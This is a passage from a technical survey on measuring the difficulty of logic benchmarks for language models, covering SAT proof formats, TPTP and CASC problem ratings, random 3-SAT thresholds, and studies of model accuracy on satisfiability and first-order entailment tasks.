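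SAT solvers commonly use another format, DRAT, which lists the clauses that the solver added or deleted. To check an added clause, a program usually assumes that every part of it is false and follows the forced consequences. If they lead to a contradiction, the clause is valid. For the four clauses about Ana, the entire DRAT proof can be one line, the empty clause, while resolution needed three steps. The one line is enough because the premise $\neg c$ forces $a$ and $b$ to be false, which contradicts $a \lor b$.

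DRAT also allows adding clauses that do not follow from earlier ones, as long as they cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. This gives DRAT the power of extended resolution. A short DRAT proof would therefore show that a ProofGrid problem is solvable, but not that it has a short resolution proof.

The checker itself could contain a bug. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) describes one response, a proof checker called VeriPB with a formally verified backend. A computer-checked mathematical proof shows that the backend works correctly.

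Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the translated proofs in PL3-PC "correct by construction", which assumes that both the prover and the translation were right. Running the proofs through ProofGrid's own NDL0 checker would test them without that assumption. Each accepted proof from a model is also independent evidence that the problem is solvable, and Gemini 3.1's accepted proofs alone cover about 72 per cent of PL3-PW.

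### Rating problems by the provers that fail

Researchers in automated theorem proving have long used provers to measure difficulty as well as solvability. TPTP has rated its problems this way since 1997. It first groups problems with similar logical features. Within each group, it ignores any prover whose solved problems all appear among those of another prover that solves more. If $S$ is the set of remaining provers, the rating of a problem $p$ is

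$$r(p) = \frac{\text{number of provers in } S \text{ that fail on } p}{\text{number of provers in } S}.$$

A rating of 0 means that every prover in $S$ solves the problem, and 1 means that none does. Suppose that four provers attempt six problems:

| Problem | A | B | C | D | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved | solved | solved | solved | 0/3 = 0.00 |
| 2 | solved | solved | solved | failed | 1/3 = 0.33 |
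| 3 | solved | failed | failed | failed | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | failed | failed | solved | failed | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 5 | failed | failed | failed | solved | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 6 | failed | failed | failed | failed | 3/3 = 1.00 |

Prover B is redundant because prover A solves every problem that B solves, plus one more. Prover D solves only as many problems as B, but it stays because no other prover solves problem 5.

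These ratings depend on which provers exist. If a new prover solved problems 1 to 5, it would make all the other provers redundant, and those five ratings would drop to zero. Ratings can also rise. GRP194+1, a TPTP problem in group theory, had a rating of 0.00 in version 2.1.0 of the library, 0.50 in version 5.3.0 and 0.22 in version 7.5.0, even though its formulas did not change.

CASC uses the ratings to select problems. Sutcliffe sets out the 2026 rules, under which problems rated from 0.21 to 0.99 are eligible, so problems 2 to 5 in the example above would qualify. This range excludes problems that most provers would solve and those that probably none would, because neither kind helps to rank the provers. Problems with other ratings become eligible only if there are too few in this range, which did not happen in 2026.

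CASC then draws eligible problems at random, subject to two main constraints:

- It limits near-duplicates. If a category needs $N$ problems and there are $L$ large groups of very similar ones, at most $N/(L+1)$ can come from each group. With 100 problems and four groups, the limit is 20 per group.
- It favours problems that are new to the library until they make up half of each category or run out. This makes it less useful to tune a prover to known problems.

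Before giving the provers the problems, CASC removes comments, shuffles the formulas, and reverses some implications and equations. It also tests the provers for soundness by giving them goals that do not follow from the axioms. A prover that "proves" one of these must be repaired or withdrawn. CASC ranks provers by the number of problems they solve with an acceptable proof or, in the division for non-theorems, an acceptable model.

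ProofGrid's problems could not appear in CASC, which excludes purely propositional problems, but ProofGrid's requirement of a proof from at least one of three provers resembles CASC's requirement of a rating below 1. ProofGrid also limits proof length. It has no equivalent of CASC's minimum rating of 0.21 and doesn't need one, because a problem that every prover solves can still separate one language model from another.

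A prover that does well in CASC doesn't necessarily find the shortest proofs. Vampire won every theorem-proving category in 2026, according to *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026), a report by FORSYTE, a research group that helps develop Vampire. CASC enters an old version of Prover9 every year as a fixed baseline for measuring progress, but Prover9 usually found the shortest proofs for ProofGrid.

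### Hard for provers and hard for language models

Some benchmark designers use solver effort to measure how hard problems are for models. *CombEval* (2026), a benchmark of counting problems, describes solver runtime as an objective measure that does not depend on any model's biases. In its results, runtime rose exponentially with the number of objects and constraints, but fell slightly as the depth of nested operations increased from one to four. *CombEval* attributes the fall to the absence of constraints in the nesting experiment. But a language model that has to keep track of the nesting might well find the deeper problems harder.

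Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *ZebraLogic* that the two kinds of difficulty go together. They generated 1,000 logic puzzles in which a model must work out, for example, who lives in each house and what they drink. For each puzzle, they counted how often the solver Z3 ran into a contradiction and had to backtrack, averaged over 32 runs. Most models of early 2025 struggled once this count exceeded 20.

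However, larger puzzles tend to have more text and require more backtracking. A puzzle with $N$ houses and $M$ attributes has $(N!)^M$ possible arrangements, so going from three houses and four attributes to four houses and five attributes raises the number from 1,296 to about 8 million. The puzzles may have been hard for the models because of their size rather than because of whatever made Z3 backtrack.

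Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tried to separate the two by comparing Tseitin formulas built on expanders with others built on ladders, which are graphs shaped like two rails joined by rungs. The formulas had similar sizes and nearly the same ratio of clauses to variables, but only the expander formulas need exponentially long resolution proofs. At about 60 variables, the SAT solver Glucose ran into 51 times as many contradictions, on average, on the expander formulas as on the ladder formulas.

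Three language models had to say whether each formula was satisfiable:

| Formulas | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tseitin on expanders (unsatisfiable) | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Tseitin on ladders (unsatisfiable) | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random, satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |

Two models did better on the ladders, as the solver did, but Llama 4 did much worse. Across all three models, the difference was 1.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The random unsatisfiable formulas were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose, but two of the models got almost none of them right.

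These results are weaker evidence than the title suggests. The tests used only formulas with 12 to 30 variables. At 12 to 24 variables, the expanders were only three to four times as hard for Glucose, and the ratio did not reach ten until 36 variables. The scores also depend heavily on which answer a model tends to give. Llama 4 was right about every satisfiable random formula and wrong about every unsatisfiable one, as a model would be if it always answered "satisfiable". If a model isn't solving the problems, its score can't show which ones are harder for it.

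In another, more informative experiment, Verma renamed the variables in pigeonhole formulas and shuffled the clauses and their parts, none of which changes the length of the shortest resolution proof. Llama 3.3 answered all five original formulas correctly but only about 7 per cent of the altered versions. Llama 4 did badly on both. So for at least one model, the way a formula was written affected accuracy far more than anything a proof-length limit could measure.

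Neither study tested proof writing, so neither settles the matter for PL3-PW. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that language models, like resolution, handle local contradictions well but have trouble with counting and parity across a whole problem. In their tests, models scored low on subset-cardinality and Tseitin problems, which fits that view. But difficulty varies even among solvers, since one that treats parity constraints as linear equations can easily solve large Tseitin formulas.

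The alternative is to measure difficulty with language models themselves. *Psychometric-Based Evaluation for Theorem Proving with Large Language Models* (2025) does this for miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems. It rates each theorem's difficulty, meaning the ability a model needs to prove it, and how well the theorem separates strong models from weak ones. This avoids assuming that the same problems are hard for provers and models. But the ratings will need regular revision to describe current models, just as TPTP's do for provers.

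## Small random 3-SAT instances near the satisfiability threshold

Easy-hard problems can come from random formulas as well as from structured families such as Tseitin formulas. A random formula has a chosen number of variables $n$ and clauses $m$, and each clause is made by picking three different variables at random and negating each with probability one half. Three variables can be negated in eight ways, so there are $8\binom{n}{3}$ possible clauses. The usual method allows repeated clauses.

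Whether a random 3-SAT formula is satisfiable depends largely on $m/n$, its ratio of clauses to variables. Adding a clause can only rule out assignments, so the probability that a formula is satisfiable falls as this ratio rises. When $n$ is large, the probability drops abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 at a ratio of about 4.267, called the satisfiability threshold.

The figure comes from a statistical physics calculation rather than a proof. *The complexity threshold of random 3-SAT* still lists it as a conjecture that 3-SAT has a single sharp threshold. *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT* (2017) sampled formulas with up to 375 variables and, under a mild assumption, put the threshold no higher than 4.262. The disagreement doesn't matter for a benchmark, because at ten variables it amounts to a twentieth of a clause.

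### The easy-hard-easy pattern

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991) argued in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* that typical instances of many NP-complete problems are easy, and that the hard ones occur near a critical value of some parameter. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) studied this effect in random 3-SAT in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*. As the ratio of clauses to variables rises, a solver's typical effort starts low, peaks near the point where half the formulas are satisfiable, and falls again.

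With few clauses, many assignments satisfy the formula, and a solver soon finds one. With many clauses, setting a few variables produces a contradiction, so the solver can backtrack early. Near the threshold, there are few or no solutions, and contradictions tend to appear only after the solver has set many variables.

"Easy-hard-easy" describes how solving effort changes with the ratio of clauses to variables at a fixed size. ProofGrid uses "easy-hard" to compare a small instance with large instances of the same problem. A ten-variable formula at the threshold is therefore in the "hard" region of the easy-hard-easy pattern and is also an easy-hard problem.

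The easy-hard-easy pattern describes typical effort and has exceptions. Gent and Walsh (1996) found regions away from the threshold where problems are usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard. Formulas well above the threshold are easy only by comparison, since large random ones still need exponentially long resolution proofs. Difficulty at the threshold also depends on the method. *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition* reports that the median running time of three local-search solvers grows only polynomially there. These solvers repeatedly adjust an assignment until it works, so they can find solutions but cannot show that none exists.

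### Ten variables and 43 clauses

For ten variables, the threshold ratio gives 43 clauses to the nearest whole number. A clause is false for one of the eight combinations of values of its three variables, so it rules out 128 of the 1,024 assignments. Any particular assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. The expected number of assignments that satisfy all 43 is

$$2^{10} \times \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{43} \approx 3.3.$$

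This is an average over formulas, and a typical formula need not have about three solutions, since some have none and others have dozens. The gap between average and typical widens with size. At 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average is about 219,000 solutions, although roughly half of the formulas have none. The other half raise the average because solutions come in groups. If the value of one variable makes no difference, flipping it produces a second solution, and several such variables can multiply the count.

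The average gives a limit on where the threshold can be. Every satisfiable formula has at least one solution, so the share of satisfiable formulas cannot exceed the average number of solutions. That number tends to zero as $n$ grows if

$$\frac{m}{n} > \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(8/7)} \approx 5.19.$$

*BeyondBench* (2025) is a suite of generated reasoning problems that includes random SAT formulas. It gives the right formula for the average but triples this cut-off to 15.6.

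### Why small formulas cross over later

Crawford and Auton, in *Experimental Results on the Crossover Point in Satisfiability Problems*, define the crossover point as the number of clauses at which half the formulas are satisfiable. For small formulas, it occurs at a clause-to-variable ratio above 4.267.

With three variables, there are only eight possible clauses, and each rules out one of the eight assignments, so a formula is unsatisfiable only if it contains all eight clauses. Thirteen random clauses, or 4.3 per variable, usually include enough repeats to miss at least one of the eight, so about 86 per cent of these formulas are satisfiable. The share drops to half only between 19 and 20 clauses, at about 6.5 per variable.

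Repeated clauses matter much less at ten variables, where there are 960 possible clauses. But solutions also have less room to cluster in small formulas. At 100 variables, half the formulas can be unsatisfiable while the average number of solutions per formula is in the hundreds of thousands. At ten variables, that average has to fall much closer to one before half the formulas are unsatisfiable.

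Crawford and Auton (1996), in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, fitted a correction to their measurements:

$$m_c = 4.258\,n + 58.26\,n^{-2/3}.$$

| Variables | Clauses at a ratio of 4.267 | Clauses at the corrected crossover | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43 | 55 | 5.5 |
| 25 | 107 | 113 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 213 | 217 | 4.3 |
| 75 | 320 | 323 | 4.3 |

Mu and Hoos (2015), in *Empirical Complexity of Random 3-SAT*, point out that for large $n$ the correction approaches 4.258, which disagrees with the physicists' value. The correction is also unreliable for very small formulas. For three variables it gives 41 clauses, about twice the true crossover. The figure of 55 for ten variables may therefore also be too high, by an unknown amount. The true crossover for ten variables cannot be above 57, because with 58 clauses the average number of solutions is below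 one half.

With ten variables, a ratio of 4.267 produces mostly satisfiable formulas, so a model that always answers "satisfiable" will score above 50 per cent. *BeyondBench* uses 4 to 12 variables and ratios up to 4.5, so most of its 3-SAT formulas would be satisfiable if it draws them without further selection. A better method is to generate formulas at each size, run a solver on them, and choose the ratio at which about half are satisfiable.

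### Checking the two answers

If a model answers "satisfiable" and gives an assignment, a program can check the assignment against each clause. For the ten-variable example, this takes at most 129 lookups.

An "unsatisfiable" answer has no certificate as short as a satisfying assignment. With ten variables, a program can try all 1,024 assignments. For larger formulas, it can record a solver's search. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* explains that when a Davis–Putnam-type backtracking solver finishes with an unsatisfiable formula, its run yields a resolution proof. The search branches on at most $n$ variables, so it has at most $2^n$ dead ends, and the proof needs at most $2^n - 1$ steps. For ten variables the maximum is 1,023 steps, though proofs usually need far fewer in practice. Limiting the number of variables therefore also limits the length of the shortest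 proof, but at 75 variables the bound is too large to be useful.

The studies below use solvers to label their problems, which makes the labels dependable. But they do not require models to prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, so a model that correctly answers "unsatisfiable" may be guessing.

### What a few solver conflicts mean

Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, applied threshold sampling to language models. They were dissatisfied with RuleTaker, a benchmark of deductions in simple English. Its language can express NP-complete problems, but most of its problems could be solved by drawing one forced conclusion after another.

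Their replacement, NLSat, turns random clauses into English rules such as "If carrot and not steak then apples". The model decides whether all the rules can be true at once. Most of the problems come from clause-to-variable ratios at which 40 to 60 per cent of formulas are satisfiable. Another version uses sentences about people and their occupations. A rule about everyone stands for one clause per person, so five to eight underlying variables expand into as many as 70.

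To measure difficulty, Richardson and Sabharwal ran the solver Z3 and counted conflicts, the contradictions that force it to backtrack.

| Problems | Variables | Mean conflicts | Median conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | not fixed | 0.0 | 0 |
| NLSat, food | 5–12 | 3.4 | 4 |
| NLSat, occupations | 16–70 | 7.6 | 6 |
| NLSat, larger food problems | 20–50 | 22.0 | 13 |

The difference between zero and four dead ends shows that a solver hardly ever had to retract a guess on RuleTaker, but did on a typical NLSat problem. Four dead ends is still very little search, and Richardson and Sabharwal acknowledge that their problems are far simpler than those in ordinary SAT research.

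Conflict counts also depend on the solver. Verma repeated a comparison of two Tseitin families with five solvers besides Glucose. The same family was harder for every solver, but how much harder varied. At about 60 variables, the median ratio of conflicts was 47 for Glucose, while the midpoint for the other five was 165. So conflict counts are useful for detecting problems that need no search and for comparing problems under the same solver, but not for comparing difficulty across solvers.

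Richardson and Sabharwal trained T5, a language model with about 770 million parameters, on the food problems. It averaged 93.4 per cent on new ones, falling from 98.0 per cent at five variables to 88.3 at twelve. A guesser would score 50. On the difficult problems with more variables than it had seen in training, its accuracy went down steadily:

| Variables | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 80.7% |
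| 30 | 72.7% |
| 40 | 61.4% |
| 50 | 51.8% |

The model had evidently learned something that worked beyond the training sizes, but not a general method. In another test, a T5 model trained on RuleTaker scored 97.5 per cent on RuleTaker but only 57.7 per cent on problems in the same language drawn from near the threshold, with five to seven variables. Some of that drop may have occurred because models often do worse on problems unlike their training data. Even so, the high RuleTaker score did not show that the model could search.

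Models trained on ten-variable problems from near the threshold scored 86.4 per cent on difficult problems with five to ten variables, compared with 78.7 per cent for models trained on problems from a wide range of clause-to-variable ratios.

### Richer English, with the same sampling

*Natural Language Satisfiability* (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2025) extended the method to sentences that propositional logic cannot express directly. One example combines three claims: all scholars love all artists, some artists are musicians, and some scholars love no musician. The three cannot all be true, because every scholar must love the artists who are also musicians.

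They defined five fragments of English and generated random problems in each. For the fragments with verbs, they varied the number of sentences relative to both nouns and verbs, so the transition is a region on a plane rather than a single ratio. They kept settings where 35 to 65 per cent of problems were satisfiable and labelled the problems with Z3. They trained T5 on 120,000 problems from one fragment at a time, and then on 600,000 from all five together. The table lists the complexity classes from easiest to hardest.

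| Fragment | Complexity of the general problem | Trained on one fragment | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements with "every", "some" and "no" | NLOGSPACE-complete | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| With relative clauses | NP-complete | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Simple statements plus verbs such as "admires" | EXPTIME-complete | 79.5% | 83.7% |
| With relative clauses and verbs combined | EXPTIME-complete | 75.1% | 83.3% |
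| With pronouns as well | NEXPTIME-complete | 70.1% | 82.2% |

Madusanka and colleagues conclude that computational complexity affects how well the models learn. The results from separate training fit that conclusion, but the richer fragments also have longer and more complicated sentences, and the two EXPTIME-complete fragments differ by more than four points. With mixed training, the gap between the first and last fragments shrinks from 18.2 points to 4.5, which would be surprising if the complexity class were the main obstacle. The class also describes how difficulty grows at large problem sizes, and these problems have at most 16 nouns.

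Madusanka and colleagues questioned how difficult the problems were because of the mixed-training result. They report that Z3 needed much more time on problems from the transition region than on ordinary random ones, but concede that some were probably trivial. Being near a crossover makes a problem's answer uncertain in advance, but finding that answer may still take little work.

Among the models tested without any special training, only GPT-4 scored clearly above chance, and its accuracy declined as the number of variables increased.

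### Asking for the assignment

Hazra and colleagues made guessing harder by asking for a solution. Their formulas had three to ten variables, at most 110 clauses, and clause-to-variable ratios from 1 to 11. They used the solver MiniSAT to label them. The model read either a list of clauses or a version in which each clause became a person's food preferences. In the food version, it had to choose dishes so that everyone got at least one thing they wanted. If no choice worked, the right answer was a pair of empty lists.

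GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well at low and high clause-to-variable ratios, but their accuracy dropped to about 10 per cent in the difficult region in between. DeepSeek-R1 did better in that region than the other models did even in the easy ones. Including examples in the prompt did not help the other models.

Formulas at high ratios are longer, so a model whose only weakness was long input should have kept getting worse instead of recovering. But the recovery does not show that the models were reasoning, because shortcuts work at both low and high ratios. At low ratios a guess often succeeds. With ten variables and ten clauses, a random assignment satisfies the formula 26 per cent of the time. At high ratios, "no solution" is almost always right, and a model can recognise such formulas by their length. Both shortcuts fail at middle ratios. The drop in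 accuracy there is therefore good evidence that these four models relied on surface cues when they were available and could not search for a solution when they were not.

Another comparison supports this reading. For satisfiable formulas, Hazra and colleagues calculated what share of all assignments were solutions. For an average formula with ten variables and 43 clauses, the share is about 0.3 per cent. Most models did better when the share was larger, as one would expect if luck helped them, but R1's accuracy hardly changed.

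R1's written reasoning also looked like a search. It tried values, worked out what those values forced, and backed up after contradictions. It made mistakes, such as considering only 47 of 48 clauses or treating a variable as still set after undoing that choice, and it sometimes stopped before trying every branch. It was less systematic when the same problem was phrased as food preferences instead of plain clauses.

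One weakness of the study is its use of 4.267 as the threshold for all sizes. With three to ten variables, the crossovers are at higher ratios and vary with size, so pooling the sizes makes the drop harder to locate. The main result still holds because Hazra and colleagues defined the difficult region as the whole range in which both satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances occur.

### Matched pairs and newer models

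*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5. In the first experiment, with 75 variables, most models answered "satisfiable" for nearly every instance. Their accuracy was therefore close to 100 per cent at a clause-to-variable ratio of 3.5 and close to zero at 5.0 and above. GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" less often as the ratio rose, but this decline was much more gradual than the decline in the proportion of instances that were actually satisfiable.

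Each unsatisfiable formula was paired with a satisfiable one made by a small edit, such as negating a variable in one clause. To remove the benefit of favouring one answer, a model got credit only if it classified both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gives 50 per cent accuracy on individual formulas but solves no pairs, and random guessing solves a quarter of the pairs on average.

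The pairs are also demanding because guessing an assignment will rarely work. The original formula had no solution, so any solution of the edited formula must violate the original version of the edited clause. The satisfiable formula is therefore likely to have few solutions.

GPT-5 solved 79 per cent of pairs with 25 variables. The other models' ordinary accuracy at that size was around 50 per cent, and many solved fewer than 20 per cent of the pairs. At 50 variables GPT-5 solved 35 per cent, but about four-fifths of its runs timed out, so this figure is a poor estimate of what it could do with more time. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so neither figure shows the limit of current models.

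Zhang and colleagues then translated the formulas into vertex-cover problems, where the task is to decide whether a limited number of nodes can touch every edge of a graph. GPT-5's score on pairs with 25 variables fell from 79 to about 27 per cent. The change of wording may have caused the drop, but so may the size of the graphs. The textbook translation uses two nodes per variable and three per clause, which would turn each formula into a graph with more than 300 nodes.

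Verma found that a reasoning model can struggle with formulas that are easy for a solver. Nemotron 3 Ultra was given random formulas of 12 to 30 variables and up to 16,384 tokens per answer. At a clause-to-variable ratio of about 3, it correctly identified the satisfiable formulas. At a ratio of about 6, where contradictions come early, it gave a verdict on 28 unsatisfiable formulas and was right about only one, although it used nearly all of its token budget on each. The solver Glucose typically needed around ten conflicts on such formulas. Hazra and colleagues saw similar behavior in R1, whose reasoning stayed long at high ratios because it kept trying new approaches before accepting that there was no solution.

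## Undecidable problems kept small in first-order logic and Lean

A program can always settle a propositional formula by trying every assignment, though this can take far too long in practice. No such exhaustive method works for first-order logic or Turing machines in general. Each benchmark problem still has a definite answer, but any program that tries to answer every problem in an undecidable family will fail on some, so the designer needs another way to find those answers.

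### Why a checker may never answer

A program can check whether first-order premises entail a conclusion by searching through all possible proofs, shortest first. If the premises entail the conclusion, the search will eventually find a proof. Otherwise it may run forever, and an unfinished search doesn't reveal whether a proof exists. Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, raise the same problem. If a machine halts, running it will eventually show this, but running it can't by itself show that it will never halt.

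To prove that an entailment fails, one can give a countermodel, which is a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Some countermodels are tiny, but others have to be infinite. Take these three premises:

- Nobody is taller than themselves.
- If $a$ is taller than $b$ and $b$ is taller than $c$, then $a$ is taller than $c$.
- For every person, someone is taller.

These premises are consistent, but only an infinite population satisfies all three, because every finite population has at least one person whom nobody exceeds. A program that searched for a population that satisfies them by trying one person, then two, then three, and so on would never finish.

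In propositional logic, capping the number of variables also caps the length of the shortest refutation, but in first-order logic no program can calculate such a limit from the length of the problem. If one could, another program could decide every entailment by checking all proofs up to that limit, which Church and Turing proved impossible. A designer who wants short proofs therefore has to limit their length directly.

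### Theorems from a prover without a goal

Quesnel and Sileo (2025), in *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem*, solved this by producing the proofs before the problems. They took axioms for algebra, field theory, geometry, set theory and topology from the TPTP library and ran the theorem prover E on them without giving it anything to prove. E combined clauses by resolution and by replacing terms with equal ones, combined the results in turn, and recorded which clauses each new one came from.

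This process is called saturation, because in principle it continues until nothing new can be derived. In practice the number of clauses grows too quickly, so a time limit stops the run. Stopping early does no harm, because every clause derived by then is a theorem with a recorded proof.

Many of these theorems are trivial or unwieldy. The program AGInTRater scored them, favouring those that are compact, link concepts that rarely occur together in the axioms, or lead to other interesting results. Quesnel and Sileo kept the highest-scoring theorems but do not claim that the scores match mathematicians' taste.

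They built three tasks from the surviving theorems and proofs:

- **Entailment.** The model reads a theorem and a set of premises and answers "True" or "False".
- **Premise selection.** The model picks the smallest set of premises that proves the theorem from a pool that also contains distractors.
- **Proof reconstruction.** The model reads the shuffled clauses of a proof and identifies the two parents of every derived clause.

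For entailment, a program starts with a set of clauses that proves the theorem in $d$ steps, then adds, removes or replaces clauses $k$ times. One printed example asks about the following statement, where $\overline{B}$ is the complement of $B$, everything outside it:

$$\text{disjoint}(A, \overline{B}) \;\lor\; A \not\subseteq B.$$

In words, a set contained in $B$ shares nothing with the complement of $B$. Two of the four premises matter. Let $w(A,B)$ name an element that $A$ and $B$ share if they are not disjoint:

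$$
\begin{aligned}
P_1:&\quad \text{disjoint}(A,\overline{B}) \lor w(A,\overline{B}) \notin B\\
P_2:&\quad \text{disjoint}(A,B) \lor w(A,B) \in C \lor A \not\subseteq C
\end{aligned}
$$

First-order clauses hold for all values of their variables, so we can replace $B$ with $\overline{B}$ and $C$ with $B$ in $P_2$. Resolving the result with $P_1$ cancels the claim that $w(A,\overline{B})$ is in $B$ and leaves the theorem. The answer is "True", and the proof takes one step. The other two premises, about images and associativity, are distractors.

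If the program had removed $P_1$ instead, the answer would be "False". A countermodel needs only one object, with "disjoint" never true and "subset" and "member" always true. Real sets do not behave this way, but the task allows only the listed premises, and the remaining ones do not rule this model out.

The prompt also lists the relevant axioms as background, with an instruction not to use them in the proof. Every theorem in the dataset follows from its axioms, so a model that ignored this instruction would have reason to answer "True" every time. The task therefore tests both reasoning and the ability to set aside what the model knows.

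### When "False" may only mean that time ran out

Vampire checks whether the altered premises still entail the theorem. A proof establishes the label "True". A countermodel establishes "False", as does running out of new inferences without reaching a contradiction. If Vampire reaches its time limit first, the question remains open.

Quesnel and Sileo claim "100% confidence up to Vampire timeouts" for the labels, but they do not explain what the generator does after a timeout. It might discard the problem, which would be safe but would favour entailments that fail for simple reasons. Or it might label the problem "False", which would leave some labels without proof.

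Some software treats a timeout as a negative answer. In unicode-fol-kit's *Source code for unicode_fol_kit.atp.vampire_entailment*, a function reads Vampire's output and reports an entailment as holding only if Vampire finds a proof, so a timeout counts the same as a countermodel. Vampire stops after 60 seconds by default, so an entailment whose proof takes 61 seconds to find would count as failed.

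Every error of this kind is a true problem labelled "False", so a strong model could lose marks for finding a proof that Vampire missed. Such errors are probably rare in this dataset, since the original premises are only a few steps from the theorem and the program makes at most six changes. Any that occur are likely to be concentrated at the hardest levels, where proofs are longest.

A safer generator would run two searches, one for a proof and one for a countermodel, and discard any problem on which both fail. Vampire already has a mode that searches for countermodels, and this mode appears in a 2025 log published by TPTP. The generator would lose problems whose only countermodels are infinite, unless Vampire made every inference it could on them without finding a proof.

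Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) included the entailment task in *Reasoning Core*, a larger suite of generated problems. They report that a theorem prover verifies the negative examples and that time limits increase with difficulty. A longer limit makes wrong labels less likely, but a timeout still doesn't disprove entailment. They acknowledge that solvers may miss edge cases and that a small fraction of problems could contain errors.

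Timeouts could affect premise selection too. To find a minimal set of premises, a program removes some and runs Vampire to check whether the rest are still enough for a proof. If Vampire ran out of time, the program might keep a premise that the proof doesn't need.

The printed example of this task has an answer key that is not minimal, though a timeout is an unlikely cause. The theorem is that if $A$ is inductive (roughly, infinite) and lies within the complement of $B$, then $B$ does not contain everything. The key lists premises 1, 3 and 7, but the first two are enough:

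$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Premise 1:}&\quad \overline{B} \subseteq C \;\lor\; V \not\subseteq B\\
\text{Premise 3:}&\quad \neg\,\text{inductive}(A) \lor C \not\subseteq \emptyset \lor A \not\subseteq C
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $V$ is the class of everything. If we substitute $\emptyset$ for $C$ in premise 1 and $\overline{B}$ for $C$ in premise 3, one resolution step cancels $\overline{B} \subseteq \emptyset$ and leaves the theorem. The mistake may be confined to the printed example, but a model that answered correctly would not match this key.

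### Scores at low effort and a perfect answer at high effort

The benchmark has 3,000 problems, with 50 for each configuration. Quesnel and Sileo defined four difficulty levels by increasing the proof depth along with the number of changes or distractors. The number of changes was 2, 3, 4 or 6 for entailment, and the number of distractors was 2, 4, 6 or 8 for premise selection. They tested GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it, all at low reasoning effort. The average scores, with the three tasks pooled, were:

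| Level | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 72% | 65% |
| Medium | 68% | 48% | 38% |
| Hard | 54% | 37% | 29% |
| Very hard | 44% | 41% | 35% |

GPT-5 got steadily worse as the problems got harder, but the smaller models did slightly better on the very hard problems than on the hard ones. This is difficult to interpret because the scores are pooled across tasks. Guessing helps far more with true-or-false questions than with reconstruction, so the average depends on the mix of tasks. Reconstruction was by far the hardest task, and the smaller models failed it almost completely.

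Quesnel and Sileo left deeper reconstruction problems out of the main test because those problems had "proved intractable". They then tried problems of depth 4 on larger models in high-effort modes, allowing about 15 minutes of reasoning. According to the main text, the resulting proof graphs were consistently wrong as a whole. Quesnel and Sileo attribute this to a core deficit in how current models plan. But in an example in their appendix, GPT-5 at high effort reconstructed a proof with all nine derivations correct. The longest chain in that proof has six steps, which is possible because "depth 4" requires only that some path from the theorem to an axiom has length four.

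GPT-5's one success shows that it can solve such a problem, but not that it can do so reliably. It also suggests that the low scores in the main test partly reflect the effort setting.

On the same problem, DeepSeek V3.1 gave only five of the nine derivations, all of them correct. The scoring rule checks that the graph has no cycles and that each derived clause has two different parents, then calculates the share of proposed steps that Vampire accepts. Applied as described, it would give this incomplete answer full marks. Lacombe and colleagues score reconstruction by comparing the model's links with those of the original proof, which penalises omissions but also penalises a valid derivation that differs from the one E found.

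### Why one-place predicates remove the problem

Restricting the logic also avoids endless searches. Monadic first-order logic allows predicates about one thing, such as "is striped", but not about two, such as "is taller than". It can't express the premises about an endless series of taller and taller people, and a program can always decide whether one statement in this logic follows from others.

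To see why, suppose a problem uses $k$ predicates and no equality sign. Each predicate is either true or false of a given object, so there are at most $2^k$ possible descriptions of an object. Two objects with the same description are interchangeable, because they satisfy the same formulas. We can therefore shrink any model to at most $2^k$ objects by keeping one object for each description that occurs in it, without changing the truth of any formula.

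A program can now test every non-empty combination of descriptions. With two predicates, there are four descriptions and $2^4 - 1 = 15$ such combinations. If none of them makes the premises true and the conclusion false, the entailment holds. The search always ends, but the number of combinations for $k$ predicates, $2^{2^k} - 1$, grows very quickly as $k$ increases.

This bound can fail if equality is allowed. The sentence "there are at least three things" uses equality but no predicates, so the bound would be one object. But the sentence is true only in models with at least three. The logic is still decidable with equality, but the models may have to be larger.

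### How QMFOL sets its answers in advance

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, built a benchmark in this fragment. They chose the fragment because it makes a problem's structure easy to control, and they do not mention decidability as a reason.

Their generator starts with a chain of rules and then widens it. Depth is the number of rules in the chain. Each unit of width adds a new predicate to one rule, either as an extra condition or as an alternative outcome. For depth 2, the chain might be "every $A$ is $B$" and "every $B$ is $C$". Two widening steps could turn it into:

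$$
A \Rightarrow B \lor E, \qquad B \land D \Rightarrow C.
$$

Cancelling $B$ merges them into one rule, $A \land D \Rightarrow C \lor E$. The generator uses this merged rule to write questions whose answers it already knows:

| Answer | Facts supplied | Conclusion to judge |
|---|---|---|
| True | Everything is $D$ and nothing is $E$ | Every $A$ is $C$ |
| False | Everything is $D$ and nothing is $E$ | Some $A$ is not $C$ |
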